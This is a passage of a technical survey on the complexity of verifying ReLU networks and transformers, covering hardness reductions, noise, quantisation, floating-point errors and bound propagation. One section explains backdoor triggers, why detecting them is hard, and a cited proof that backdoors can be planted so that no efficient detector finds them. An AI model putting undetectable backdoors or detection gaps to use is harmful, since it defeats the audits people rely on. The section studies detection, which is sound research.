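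Suppose there are three colours with two points each. Every point gets a whole number as its code: 1 and 2 for red, 4 and 8 for green, and 13 and 21 for blue. An input selects a point by being equal to its code. Froese and colleagues choose the codes so that no two pairs have the same sum, which lets the network recognise a link from the sum of two inputs. The network adds up two kinds of narrow spikes, each made from three ReLUs:

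- For each point, a spike that reaches 1 when the input for its colour equals its code, and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8.
- For each link, a spike that reaches 1 when the two inputs for its colours add up to the sum of its codes, and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/4.

If the links are 1–4, 1–21 and 4–21, the input (1, 4, 21) hits three point spikes and three link spikes, so the output is 6. If 8–21 replaces 4–21, the same input gives 5, and no other input gives more.

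The reduction still works with fractional inputs. Each of the three inputs can be on at most one point spike, and each of the three pairs of inputs can be on at most one link spike, so an output above 5 needs all six spikes to be above zero. Each input must then be within 1/8 of a point's code, which puts the sum of any two inputs within 1/4 of the sum of their codes. Only a link between the two corresponding points can produce a spike there. In general, the output reaches $k + k(k-1)/2$ if a suitable choice of points exists. Otherwise, it is at least 1 lower for all inputs.

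Each ReLU in this network has at most two inputs, and the weights and biases grow only polynomially with the graph, so the problem is still hard with sparse connections and modest weights. Froese and colleagues also show that the problem stays W[1]-hard when all biases are zero. With $h$ hidden layers, it is W[$h$]-hard, because each additional layer can evaluate another level of "and" or "or".

They also proved a more precise lower bound by showing that an algorithm whose exponent grew more slowly than $d$ would refute the exponential-time hypothesis about 3-SAT. In September 2026, Froese and colleagues described enumerating the regions as essentially optimal on this basis. OpenAI's algorithm refuted the hypothesis the following month, so this result no longer proves that the exponent must grow in proportion to $d$.

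If the hypothesis fails, the W[1]-hardness still holds. The exponent must then grow with $d$ unless every problem in W[1] is fixed-parameter tractable, which the failure of the hypothesis does not imply. However, an exponent that grows like $\sqrt{d}$ becomes conceivable.

### No negative weights after the first layer

Froese and colleagues suggest special architectures, such as input-convex networks, as one way around these results. Only the weights on the inputs can be negative in these networks, so the output is a convex function, which curves upwards like a bowl. One linear program finds its minimum over the allowed inputs, so a verifier can check in polynomial time that the output never falls below a given limit. Checking that it never rises above a limit is still hard, because the maximum-cut network is input-convex.

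The table lists how hard it is to find out whether a counterexample exists under each restriction.

| Restriction | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer, one output | NP-complete |
| Only one negative weight value, zero and one positive value | NP-complete |
| One input per ReLU, several outputs | NP-complete |
| One input per ReLU, one hidden layer, one output, separate input ranges | polynomial |
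| Two inputs per ReLU, one hidden layer, one output | NP-complete |
| Four ReLUs per layer, four inputs | NP-complete if depth can grow |
| Two ReLUs per layer | open |
| One ReLU per layer | polynomial |
| One input | NP-complete if depth can grow |
| Fixed depth and fixed number of inputs | polynomial, with an exponent that grows with the number of inputs |
| Fixed total number of ReLUs | polynomial, with an exponent that doesn't grow |
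| No negative weights after the first layer | polynomial for a lower limit on the output, NP-complete for an upper limit |

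## Accepting approximate answers or adding random noise

Neither accepting approximate answers nor adding random noise makes verification easy for every network. Someone who cannot restrict the network might accept a distance within a factor of two of the correct one. They might also add a little random noise, in the hope that the hard networks depend on finely tuned weights and would become easy to verify.

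### Approximating the distance to a counterexample

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, studied the distance $r_0$ from a given input to the nearest counterexample, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to the input's coordinates. An algorithm approximates $r_0$ within a factor $\alpha$ if it always returns a distance $r$ with $r_0/\alpha \le r \le r_0$. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of $0.99 \ln n$ for networks with $n$ ReLUs. For 10,000 ReLUs, this factor is about 9.

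The proof starts from the set cover problem: given $d$ sets that together contain $n$ elements, choose as few sets as possible so that every element is in a chosen set. Approximating the smallest number within a factor of $0.99 \ln n$ is NP-hard. The network has one input per set. All inputs start at 0, and raising one to 1 chooses its set.

Fractions again cause trouble. Take three elements and the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. The smallest cover has two sets. If an element counted as covered whenever the inputs of its sets added up to 1, the input (½, ½, ½) would cover everything with a total change of only 1.5. Weng and colleagues therefore pass each input $u$ through

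$$-\max\left(0,\ \tfrac1d - u\right) + \max\left(0,\ u - 1 + \tfrac1d\right)$$

which is positive only if $u$ is above $1 - 1/d$. For each element, the network takes the largest of these values among the sets that contain it. The output is the smallest result over all elements, so it is positive only if every element is covered. In the example, two inputs must exceed 2/3. In general, if the smallest cover has $t$ sets, the distance is $t(1 - 1/d)$, and approximating one approximates the other equally well.

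Strictly, $n$ in this proof is the number of elements. The network needs more ReLUs to process the sets and to take maxima and minima, so the factor is some constant times the logarithm of the total number of ReLUs. Weng and colleagues also ruled out some slower algorithms, assuming the exponential-time hypothesis.

Choosing every set gives a counterexample in these networks, so only the distance to the nearest one is unknown. For other networks, approximating that distance is harder than the logarithmic factor suggests. In the earlier 3-SAT network with two hidden layers, the maximum output over all real inputs is the largest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy. Subtracting $m - \frac12$ makes the output positive only if all $m$ clauses are true. We then add a new input $x_0$ and the term $\max(0,\ x_0 - R)$ to the output, and start with $x_0 = 0$ and every variable at ½. If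 the formula is satisfiable, a counterexample lies within $n/2$, where $n$ is now the number of variables. If not, every counterexample has $x_0 > R$. Writing down $R = 2^n$ takes only $n + 1$ bits, so approximating the distance is NP-hard even within a factor of $2^n/n$.

These are worst-case results. On small trained networks, a fast method from the 2018 paper gave lower bounds within a factor of two to three of the exact distance.

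### Approximating the maximum output

To check that an output stays below a limit, a verifier needs its maximum over the allowed inputs. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with one hidden layer and no biases ever gives a positive output. Their network is like the maximum-cut network, except that each link has a whole-number weight, which can be negative:

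$$y = \sum_{\text{links } i,j} w_{ij}\,|x_i - x_j|$$

Suppose all inputs lie between 0 and 1. A random threshold in this range divides the points into two groups, those whose inputs exceed it and the rest. It separates $i$ from $j$ with probability $|x_i - x_j|$, so $y$ is the average total weight of the links between the groups. Some division must have a total at least as large as $y$, so the output can be positive only if some division has a positive total. Deciding whether such a division exists is NP-complete.

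For example, suppose the links between three points a, b and c have weights 2 for a–b, −1 for b–c and −3 for a–c. Separating b from the others gives a total of 2 − 1 = 1, the maximum. If the weight of a–b is 1 instead, no division has a positive total, and the maximum is 0.

The maximum of such a network is either 0 or at least 1. An algorithm that approximated it within a factor of a million would have to return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would solve the exact problem. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2025) rules out approximation within any constant factor. The 2026 paper on parameterized hardness by Froese and colleagues extends this to any multiplicative factor, for a maximum over inputs limited by linear inequalities.

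The hardness depends little on which inputs are allowed. Without biases, halving every input halves the output, so if any input gives a positive output, so do inputs arbitrarily close to zero. Adding suitable biases moves this behavior from zero to any other point. The 2024 paper concludes that checking an upper limit on the output is coNP-hard for any fixed set of allowed inputs that contains a small ball.

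However, a multiplicative factor depends on where zero is. Adding 1 to the output changes the two cases from 0 and at least 1 to 1 and at least 2, and then only factors below 2 are ruled out. A more natural goal for verification is a value within some fixed error $e$ of the true maximum. This would let a verifier decide whether the network stays within an upper limit whenever the true maximum is more than $e$ away from that limit.

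Approximating a network's maximum output to within certain additive errors is also NP-hard. Sälzer and Lange's one-hidden-layer network has a maximum of $n/2$ if the formula is satisfiable and at most $n/2 - 1$ if not, so an approximation with error below ½ would distinguish the two cases. Multiplying the output weights by 100 raises this limit to 50. If the weights have to stay small, adding the outputs of 100 separate copies of the network also makes the gap 100 times larger. But the network then grows by the same factor, so copying does not settle whether an error proportional to the network's size is achievable.

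### Smoothed analysis

The simplex method shows why noise might help. It solves a linear program by moving from corner to corner of the set of allowed solutions, improving the objective as it goes. It is fast in practice, but the usual versions visit exponentially many corners on some specially constructed linear programs.

Spielman and Teng (2008), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, explained this with smoothed running time, a measure they first presented in 2001. For each input, the running time is averaged over small Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise added to the input's numbers, and the smoothed running time is the largest of these averages. They proved that for a version of the simplex method, it is polynomial in the size of the linear program and in $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

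Their survey, also called *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, suggests plotting the running time over all possible inputs and then blurring the plot slightly. The smoothed running time is the highest peak that remains. Blurring lowers isolated spikes but not a broad plateau of hard inputs.

Noise also makes knapsack easy. According to *Smoothed Analysis of the Art Gallery Problem* (2018), an optimization problem over 0-or-1 variables has a smoothed polynomial algorithm exactly when it has an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of its numbers, rather than in how many digits they have. Knapsack has an algorithm of this second kind because it is hard only when its numbers are very precise.

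ReLU verification is hard even when the weights take only three different values, so in that sense the hardness doesn't depend on precise numbers. However, many of the reductions depend on whether an output can reach an exact value, and random changes to the weights could easily prevent that.

### A margin that grows with the formula

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, builds a network whose answer survives the noise. It has one hidden layer, inputs between 0 and 1, and four ReLUs for each clause. Let $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_3$ be the values of the clause's literals, where a variable $x$ gives $x$ and its negation gives $1 - x$. The clause contributes

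$$\frac23 \sum_{j=1}^{3} \max\left(0,\ \ell_j - \tfrac12\right) - \max\left(0,\ \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \ell_3}{3} - \frac13\right)$$

to the output. If every input is 0 or 1, each true literal adds 1/3, and the last ReLU removes the surplus when more than one literal is true:

| True literals | First three ReLUs | Last ReLU | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
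| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

The running formula gives 1 at (1,1,0), where all three clauses are true, and 2/3 at (0,0,0), where one is false.

Fractional inputs never do better than the assignment they round to. If a clause is false after rounding, all its literals are at most ½. Its first three ReLUs then output 0, and the last can only subtract. If the clause is true after rounding, it still contributes at most 1/3. This is because each of the first three terms is at most $\ell_j/3$, so together they are at most the average of the literals, and the last ReLU subtracts whatever part of that average exceeds 1/3. The maximum output for a formula with $m$ clauses is therefore

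$$\frac{m - u}{3}$$

where $u$ is the fewest clauses that any assignment makes false.

An unsatisfiable formula may have $u = 1$, which lowers the maximum by only 1/3. To get a larger difference, Soltanalian uses Johan Håstad's 2001 theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false. This holds even if every formula is known to be of one kind or the other. The maximum is $m/3$ for the first kind and at most $3m/10$ for the second. The specification requires the output never to exceed $19m/60$, halfway between these two values, so every network in the reduction breaks or meets it by a margin of at least $m/60$.

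This also partly answers the question about additive error. Håstad's theorem still holds if the share of false clauses is any fixed fraction below an eighth, so computing the maximum of these networks with an error of, for example, $m/49$ is NP-hard. Some assignment always satisfies at least seven-eighths of the clauses, so the maximum lies between $7m/24$ and $m/3$, and always answering $5m/16$ gives an error of at most $m/48$ without any computation. For other networks with small weights, these results don't rule out an efficient approximation whose error is a larger share of the network's size but still useful.

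### Why the growing margin survives noise

Soltanalian starts with a network whose weights lie between −1 and 1 and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. Soltanalian then clips the noisy values to the range from −2 to 2 and rounds them to finitely many digits.

Since the inputs are at most 1 and the noisy output weights at most 2, changing a hidden weight by 0.001 shifts the output by at most 0.002. Soltanalian adds up the largest possible shifts from all the weights and biases, which number at most $14m + 4$. On average, this total is at most about $0.009m$, whatever the input. The margin of $m/60$, or about $0.017m$, is almost twice as large.

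A margin that stayed at 1/6, as it does when an unsatisfiable formula has only one false clause, would soon be too small:

| Clauses | Total shift, average at most | Constant margin | Growing margin | Chance of a changed answer, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 1.07 | 0.0003 |
| 640 | 5.7 | 0.17 | 10.7 | $2 \times 10^{-35}$ |
| 6,400 | 57 | 0.17 | 107 | $4 \times 10^{-348}$ |

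The last column applies to the growing margin. The total shift varies between draws of the noise, but this variation grows only like $\sqrt m$, while the unused part of the margin grows like $m$. Soltanalian proves that the answer stays the same with probability at least $1 - e^{-m/8}$.

The totals in the table overstate the effect of the noise because they assume that all the shifts have the same sign. At any one input, positive and negative shifts would partly cancel, but the net shift would still typically grow like $\sqrt m$ and eventually exceed any constant margin.

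Soltanalian illustrated the difference by joining copies of a network built from the unsatisfiable formula with all eight clauses on three variables, then measuring the noise level at which the total shift exceeded the margin in half of the trials. When the margin grew with the number of copies, this level fell only from 0.00115 for one copy to 0.00113 for 128. With a constant margin, it fell to 0.0000085 for 128 copies.

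A constant margin is enough if the noise may shrink as the network grows. With $\sigma = 1/(1000m)$, the average total shift is at most about 0.02, well below 1/6. A smoothed polynomial algorithm would still have to run in polynomial time at this noise level, because $1/\sigma$ is only $1000m$. The hardness of ordinary 3-SAT therefore rules out such an algorithm under the same assumption about randomized algorithms. With the growing margin, verification also stays hard at a fixed noise level, however large the network.

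### The assumption and the limits

The theorem assumes that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every instance. Repeating the algorithm and taking the majority answer can make this probability arbitrarily small. Most complexity theorists believe that BPP equals P, in which case the assumption is equivalent to P ≠ NP.

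Suppose that an exact verifier took polynomial time on average on these noisy networks. To decide whether one of Håstad's formulas is satisfiable, a randomized algorithm could proceed as follows:

1. Build the network for the formula, using 64 copies of the formula so that $m$ is at least 64.
2. Add the noise.
3. Run the verifier, and stop it if it takes more than 100 times its average running time.
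4. Answer "satisfiable" if the verifier finds a counterexample.

The noise changes the right answer with probability at most 0.0004. The verifier runs out of time with probability at most 0.01, and imperfect sampling of the noise adds at most another 0.01. The total error probability is therefore at most 0.0204, well below the 1/3 that BPP allows, so NP would be contained in BPP.

The verifier in this argument receives the noisy weights and checks only the network they define. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* distinguishes this problem from verification that treats the weights as uncertain.

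An adversary still chooses the original network. The noise changes its weights but not its design, which has four ReLUs for each clause and connections that follow the formula. The input limits and output threshold also stay exact, and the theorem doesn't cover noise large enough to overwhelm the original weights. Soltanalian notes that polynomial algorithms may still exist for networks with few inputs or with margins that result from training. The theorem doesn't establish how long a verifier will take on a typical trained network, with or without added noise.

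## Harder questions and other kinds of arithmetic

The hardness results so far concern whether some allowed input makes a network with known weights break a linear rule in exact arithmetic. For ReLU networks, this problem is in NP. Verification can fall outside NP if the rule is more complicated, the weights are uncertain, or the network runs many times in a row. The number format and the activation function also affect its complexity.

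### "Exists" and "for all"

Adrian Wurm's *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* explains why so many verification problems are NP-complete or coNP-complete. We can describe a ReLU network with a formula about as long as the network itself, by joining each ReLU's active and inactive conditions with "or" and including the equations for the weighted sums. The formula contains sums and comparisons of unknowns, and products of unknowns with fixed weights, but no products of two unknowns. We state a question about the network by putting "exists" or "for all" in front of this formula. "Unsafe" is an "exists" statement about the allowed inputs, and "safe" is a "for all" statement.

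In 1985, Eduardo Sontag proved that the difficulty of deciding such sentences depends on how often "exists" and "for all" alternate. Sentences that use only "exists" give an NP-complete problem, and sentences that use only "for all" give a coNP-complete one. Each further alternation moves the problem up one level in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes with NP and coNP on its first level. For a second-level problem that begins with "exists", a "yes" answer still has short evidence, but checking it may mean solving a coNP-complete problem. If P = NP, every level equals P, but most theorists believe that the levels are all different.

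Several rules that look unlike robustness stay on the first level of the polynomial hierarchy. For example, a lender may require that a risk score never fall when a risk factor rises. This is a "for all" statement about pairs of inputs, so a verifier can check it by running two copies of the network side by side. The same method works for the privacy rule that the output must not depend on certain secret inputs, with both copies given the same public inputs. Checking either rule is coNP-complete, so existing exact verifiers can handle both after some translation.

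The privacy rule is too strict for most trained networks, because their outputs usually depend on the secret at least slightly. A more useful rule would require that for every input from one group of people, there exists an input from another group with nearly the same output. Checking this rule involves one alternation between "for every" and "there exists", so the problem is at most on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Wurm conjectures that it is among the hardest problems on that level.

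### Searching for a trigger

A network with a backdoor behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels with particular values, in which case it always gives the label the attacker chose. Detecting a backdoor means deciding whether some patch values make the network give the attacker's label for all values of the other inputs. Wurm proves that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy if the patch values come from a finite list, which places it one level above checking robustness.

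The proof uses the network with two hidden layers that counts true clauses, set to give the attacker's label whenever at least one clause is false. In the running formula, let the patch cover a and c, and leave b free. Setting a = c = 0 makes the second clause true and reduces the other two to "b" and "not b". No value of b satisfies both, so a = c = 0 is a trigger. If the patch covers only c, there is no trigger, because a = b = 1 satisfies the formula whatever c is. In general, a trigger is a choice of values for the patch's variables that makes the rest of the formula unsatisfiable.

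A robustness verifier can check one candidate trigger at a time. For a patch of nine black-or-white pixels, this takes 512 checks. With 256 levels of brightness per pixel, it takes $2^{72}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no scheme that makes only polynomially many robustness checks is always correct. Practical scanners use heuristics to search for likely triggers.

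Some scanners let the patch take any real values so that they can improve it gradually, but this changes the problem. One example is a network built from the single clause (a or not a or a), with a patch that covers a. The clause is true for a = 0 and for a = 1, so neither value is a trigger. But at a = ½ this network gives both literals the value 0, and the clause counts as false. The scanner would then report a trigger that no patch of 0s and 1s could contain. Wurm offers this as a possible reason why scanners reconstruct triggers that nobody planted, though the example is a single artificial formula. The real-valued problem is also on the second level at most, but it is not known whether it is equally hard.

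Wurm contrasts the worst-case result with a 2022 proof by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, who showed how to plant a backdoor that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detector can find.

### Uncertain weights

Memory faults can change a network's weights, and analogue chips never reproduce them exactly. This raises the question of whether there exist weights within given tolerances, and an allowed input, that together produce a bad output. Sontag's theorem does not apply here, because each unit multiplies an unknown weight by an unknown value. The theorem therefore cannot be used to show that the question is in NP, even though the question uses only "exists".

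Suppose two weights $x$ and $y$ can each lie anywhere between ½ and 2, and a bad output requires

$$x \cdot y = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad x = y + y$$

Substituting the second condition into the first gives $2y^2 = 1$, so the only solution is $y = 1/\sqrt2$ and $x = \sqrt2$. Both numbers are irrational, so they can't serve as short evidence the way solutions of linear programs can.

A very simple network can impose these conditions. It passes a constant input of 1 through a connection with weight $x$ and then through one with weight $y$, and the specification requires the result, $xy$, to be 1. To compare $x$ with $y + y$, the network must also output $y$, so a second connection from the constant input reuses the same stored weight. Longer chains of connections multiply more unknowns together and give polynomials of higher degree.

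Such problems belong to a class called the existential theory of the reals, written ∃ℝ, which contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The class includes all of NP and is probably larger. Wurm proves that verification with uncertain weights is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks without ReLUs, in which every unit just passes on its weighted sum. When the weights are known, a single linear program can verify such a network. The problem stays ∃ℝ-complete even if the tolerances shrink like any fixed power of 1/n, where n is the number of weights. No mixed-integer linear program of polynomial size can encode the problem unless ∃ℝ = NP.

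Wurm's proof needs some weights to be used on two connections each. Image networks routinely reuse weights, since they apply the same small set across the whole image. The complexity is open if the network uses every weight only once, or if only one weight is uncertain.

The table collects these questions, along with two more that Wurm places only roughly.

| Question about a ReLU network | Pattern | Difficulty |
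|---|---|---|
| Does some allowed input give a bad output? | exists | NP-complete |
| Does the output never fall when a given input rises? | for all | coNP-complete |
| Does one patch from a finite list force a label on all inputs? | exists, for all | complete for the second level |
| Does every allowed input have a nearby input with a different label? | for all, exists | second level at most |
| Can weights within tolerances and some input give a bad output? | exists, with products of unknowns | ∃ℝ-complete |
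| Can changing at most $k$ weights make the network safe? | exists, for all, with products of unknowns | one level above ∃ℝ at most |

### Quantised networks

Computers don't calculate with exact real numbers. A quantised network stores its weights and does its arithmetic at limited precision, often with only a few bits per number. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) worked out when this limited precision changes how hard verification is.

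Finding a counterexample to a linear specification is still NP-complete when the network is already quantised. The problem is in NP because every number in an input has few bits, so the input can serve as evidence. The reduction from 3-SAT still works because its gadgets need only the constants 0, ½ and 1, and enough bits to count the clauses.

Bit-vector specifications are more expressive than linear ones because they can refer to individual bits, as in "the last bit of the output is 1". They don't make verification any harder for a network that is already quantised. They do make it harder when the number format is a separate part of the problem, as when someone trains a network in high precision and wants to know whether it would be safe in another format. The problem then states the format's width as an ordinary number. A width of 1,000,000 bits takes only seven digits to write, but an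 input in that format has a million bits per number, which is too long for the short evidence that NP requires.

With this combination, verification is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of bits after the point. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Little memory is enough because a program can add long numbers from right to left while storing only its position and the carries. Alsmann and colleagues build a machine that does this for all the units at once as it reads the input bit by bit.

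Floating-point numbers have an exponent, as in scientific notation, so a program must align two numbers before adding them. If the exponents can be long, this can require an enormous shift, and the machine would have to store too many bits. For floating-point formats in general, Alsmann and colleagues therefore prove only that the problem is PSPACE-hard and in NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have evidence of at most exponential length that a computer can check in exponential time.

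| Network and number format | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Separate format, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Separate format, floating-point with exponents of fixed length | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Separate format, any floating-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |

The NP-completeness results for separate formats look less secure than the rest. The proof uses a bound on the solutions of exact linear programs to show that a short counterexample exists, but it includes no argument that the bound still holds after rounding.

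Henzinger and colleagues proved the PSPACE-hardness in 2021, and many readers concluded that quantisation itself makes verification harder. Alsmann and colleagues call this a misunderstanding and attribute the hardness to the richer specifications. But their table suggests that the format matters just as much, because the problem is still in NP with bit-vector specifications alone.

### When a proof fails in floating-point code

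Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, while the computer that runs it rounds after every operation. A proof about the real-valued network may then be false for the program. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives an example with the activation function SoftSign:

$$\text{SoftSign}(x) = \frac{x}{1 + |x|}$$

In exact arithmetic, this function always increases with $x$. In the common 32-bit format, it falls from 0.9375 at $x = 15$ to about 0.93749994 at $x \approx 15.0000029$. The format's numbers are twice as far apart just above 16 as just below it, so the computer rounds the denominator up from 16.0000029 to about 16.0000038, which makes the fraction too small.

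An error of this size matters if a proof depends on a very small margin between two labels. It can also grow as it passes through many layers. The order of additions matters too, because $(a + b) + c$ and $a + (b + c)$ can round differently. The usual file format for exchanging networks doesn't fix this order. Alsmann and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Jia and Rinard showing that such mismatches can invalidate a verifier's guarantees.

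One remedy is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 tasks written in C, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each task had a known answer and a limit of 15 minutes of processor time. On average, the verifiers returned the right answer on 11% of the tasks, a wrong one on 3%, and no verdict on the rest.

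| Kind of task | Right, on average | Wrong, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 16% | 14% |
| Networks built from logic formulas | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Networks trained for control tasks | 3% | 0% |

The verifiers' results varied widely around the averages. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also reported 121 bugs that did not exist. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. Only PeSCo made the most dangerous kind of error, a false "safe". It did so ten times, always on networks built from satisfiable formulas. ESBMC could solve such networks only if the formula had five or eight variables.

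Many of the false alarms came from calls to standard mathematical functions, such as the exponential. When Manino and colleagues supplied the code for these functions, CBMC's false alarms on the affected tasks almost disappeared. Since then, the 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 tasks but got ten others wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 but made no errors.

Alsmann and colleagues conclude from their NP-completeness results that sound verifiers for quantised networks with linear specifications are feasible. But so far, the software verifiers struggle with networks far smaller than those that real-valued verifiers can handle.

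### Smooth activation functions

Many networks use smooth functions instead of ReLUs, such as the sigmoid $1/(1 + e^{-z})$ or the similar tanh. Fixing an activation pattern does not make a smooth function linear, so the pattern can't serve as evidence for these networks. Wurm notes that finding a counterexample is ∃ℝ-hard for the usual sigmoid-shaped functions. The exponential also makes the conditions non-polynomial, and according to Bournez and colleagues, whether any algorithm can always decide them depends on contested hypotheses.

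Allowing a small tolerance avoids the difficulty. Suppose an output of at least 1 is bad, and the tolerance $\delta$ is 0.01. The verifier must answer "unsafe" if some allowed input produces an output of at least 0.99, and "safe" if every output is below 0.98. If the largest output is between these values, either answer is acceptable. Bournez and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete for tanh, the sigmoid and most other activation functions in use, even with at most six units per layer.

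The problem is in NP because approximate evidence is now enough. Given an input with finitely many digits, a computer can calculate the output to within 0.0025 and accept the input if the result is at least 0.985. This test always accepts an input whose true output is 0.99 or more and always rejects one whose true output is below 0.98.

The problem is NP-hard because smooth units can approximate ReLUs. For example, $\ln(1 + e^{100z})/100$ is never more than 0.007 away from $\max(0, z)$. Replacing every ReLU in a hard network with a close enough approximation changes the output by less than the tolerance, so the answer stays the same.

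### Applying one network repeatedly

A network that controls a vehicle runs repeatedly, and each decision affects the situation it faces next. Verifying such a system means checking whether it can ever reach a bad state, or whether it can reach one within $T$ steps. Bournez and colleagues study a simple version in which a ReLU network maps four numbers to four numbers, which become its next input. No layer has more than four ReLUs, and at that width verifying a single run of a deep network is already NP-complete.

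The difficulty depends on how the problem states the limit $T$:

- If the limit appears as $T$ tally marks, the problem is NP-complete. A million steps then make the problem at least a million symbols long, so a computer can simulate every step in time polynomial in that length.
- If the limit appears in ordinary digits, the problem is NEXP-complete. A million takes only seven digits, so the number of steps can be exponential in the length of the problem.
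- If there is no limit, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

NEXP-complete problems are provably outside P, whether or not P = NP. The undecidability comes from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. The network can simulate any program one step at a time, with "the program has stopped" as the bad state. The problem is undecidable even with a single starting state. A simulation will eventually find the bad state if the system reaches it, but otherwise it may run forever without an answer.

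These simulations need unlimited precision. The network stores the program's memory in base-4 digits, and each move along that memory multiplies a number by 4, so an error of size $\varepsilon$ grows to about $4^k \varepsilon$ after $k$ moves. If the four numbers have 32 bits each, the system has at most $2^{128}$ states and must eventually repeat one, so the question is decidable in principle. Bournez and colleagues also expect verification to be easier for networks that never increase the distance between two states, because these can't shift new digits into a position where the network can read them.

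### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, read a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). In an attention layer, each position scores other positions and takes in information from those with high scores. The basic verification question is whether the model accepts at least one text, where "accepting" can mean producing any output one wants to rule out.

This question can be undecidable if texts can have any length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proved this for a model whose attention uses only the highest-scoring positions and which receives detailed information about each token's position. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proved it for a much simpler model, with two layers of the usual softmax attention and no information about token order.

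The simpler model only counts tokens, but it can test polynomial conditions on the counts. For example, it could accept a text with $p$ copies of "a" and $q$ copies of "b" exactly when $p^2 - 2q^2 = 1$. The text "aaabb" passes, since $9 - 8 = 1$. Deciding whether such a model accepts at least one text therefore includes deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. This is Hilbert's tenth problem, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm solves it.

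Limited precision makes the question decidable but still extremely hard. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) considers transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other, and proves that deciding whether such a model accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory, and its hardest problems are provably outside P. Deciding whether two such models accept the same texts is equally hard.

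The proof depends on small models that accept only very long texts. A transformer can check that a text counts upwards, as in "00#01#10#11#", because each "#" can attend to the previous one and compare the numbers before them. With $n$-bit numbers, such a text has $2^n$ entries. Bergsträßer and colleagues use these entries as labels for the digits of a second counter, which has $2^n$ bits. To check that counter, each digit attends to the latest earlier digit with the same label. The size of the model grows only polynomially with $n$, but the shortest text it accepts has at least $2^{2^n}$ symbols, which is about $10^{308}$ for $n = 10$.

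Models in use have a maximum text length, which rules out such texts. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved that with a length limit, the question is NP-complete if the limit is written in tally marks and NEXP-complete if it is written in digits. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) gives a matching result for a small model with finite arithmetic and two attention layers. With the limit in tally marks, it is coNP-complete to decide whether the model avoids a given output on every text from a simply described set.

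Even if texts are limited to 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ of them. The verification methods for transformers that Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange surveyed in 2024 were all incomplete. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot encode large counters, because their hardness proof would not apply to these.

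## How exact verifiers search for an answer

The simplest exact verifier for a ReLU network solves one linear program for each activation pattern to look for a counterexample with that pattern. At a million linear programs per second, this takes up to 13 days for a network with 40 ReLUs and more than $10^{76}$ years for one with 300. Katz and colleagues observed that general logic solvers have the same problem when each ReLU is encoded as an "either active or inactive" condition, so they can handle only very small networks.

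Faster verifiers rule out many patterns at once, and the main tool for this is a guaranteed range for each value inside the network.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation pushes the input ranges through the network, layer by layer. To find the largest possible value of a weighted sum, a verifier takes the top of the range for every term with a positive weight and the bottom for every term with a negative weight. The smallest value works the other way round. For example, suppose that two ReLUs receive the sums

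$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2 - 0.4, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2$$

The ranges of these sums depend on the allowed inputs:

| Range of $x_1$ | Range of $x_2$ | Range of $z_1$ | Range of $z_2$ | Cases to examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.4 to 1.6 | −1 to 1 | 4 |

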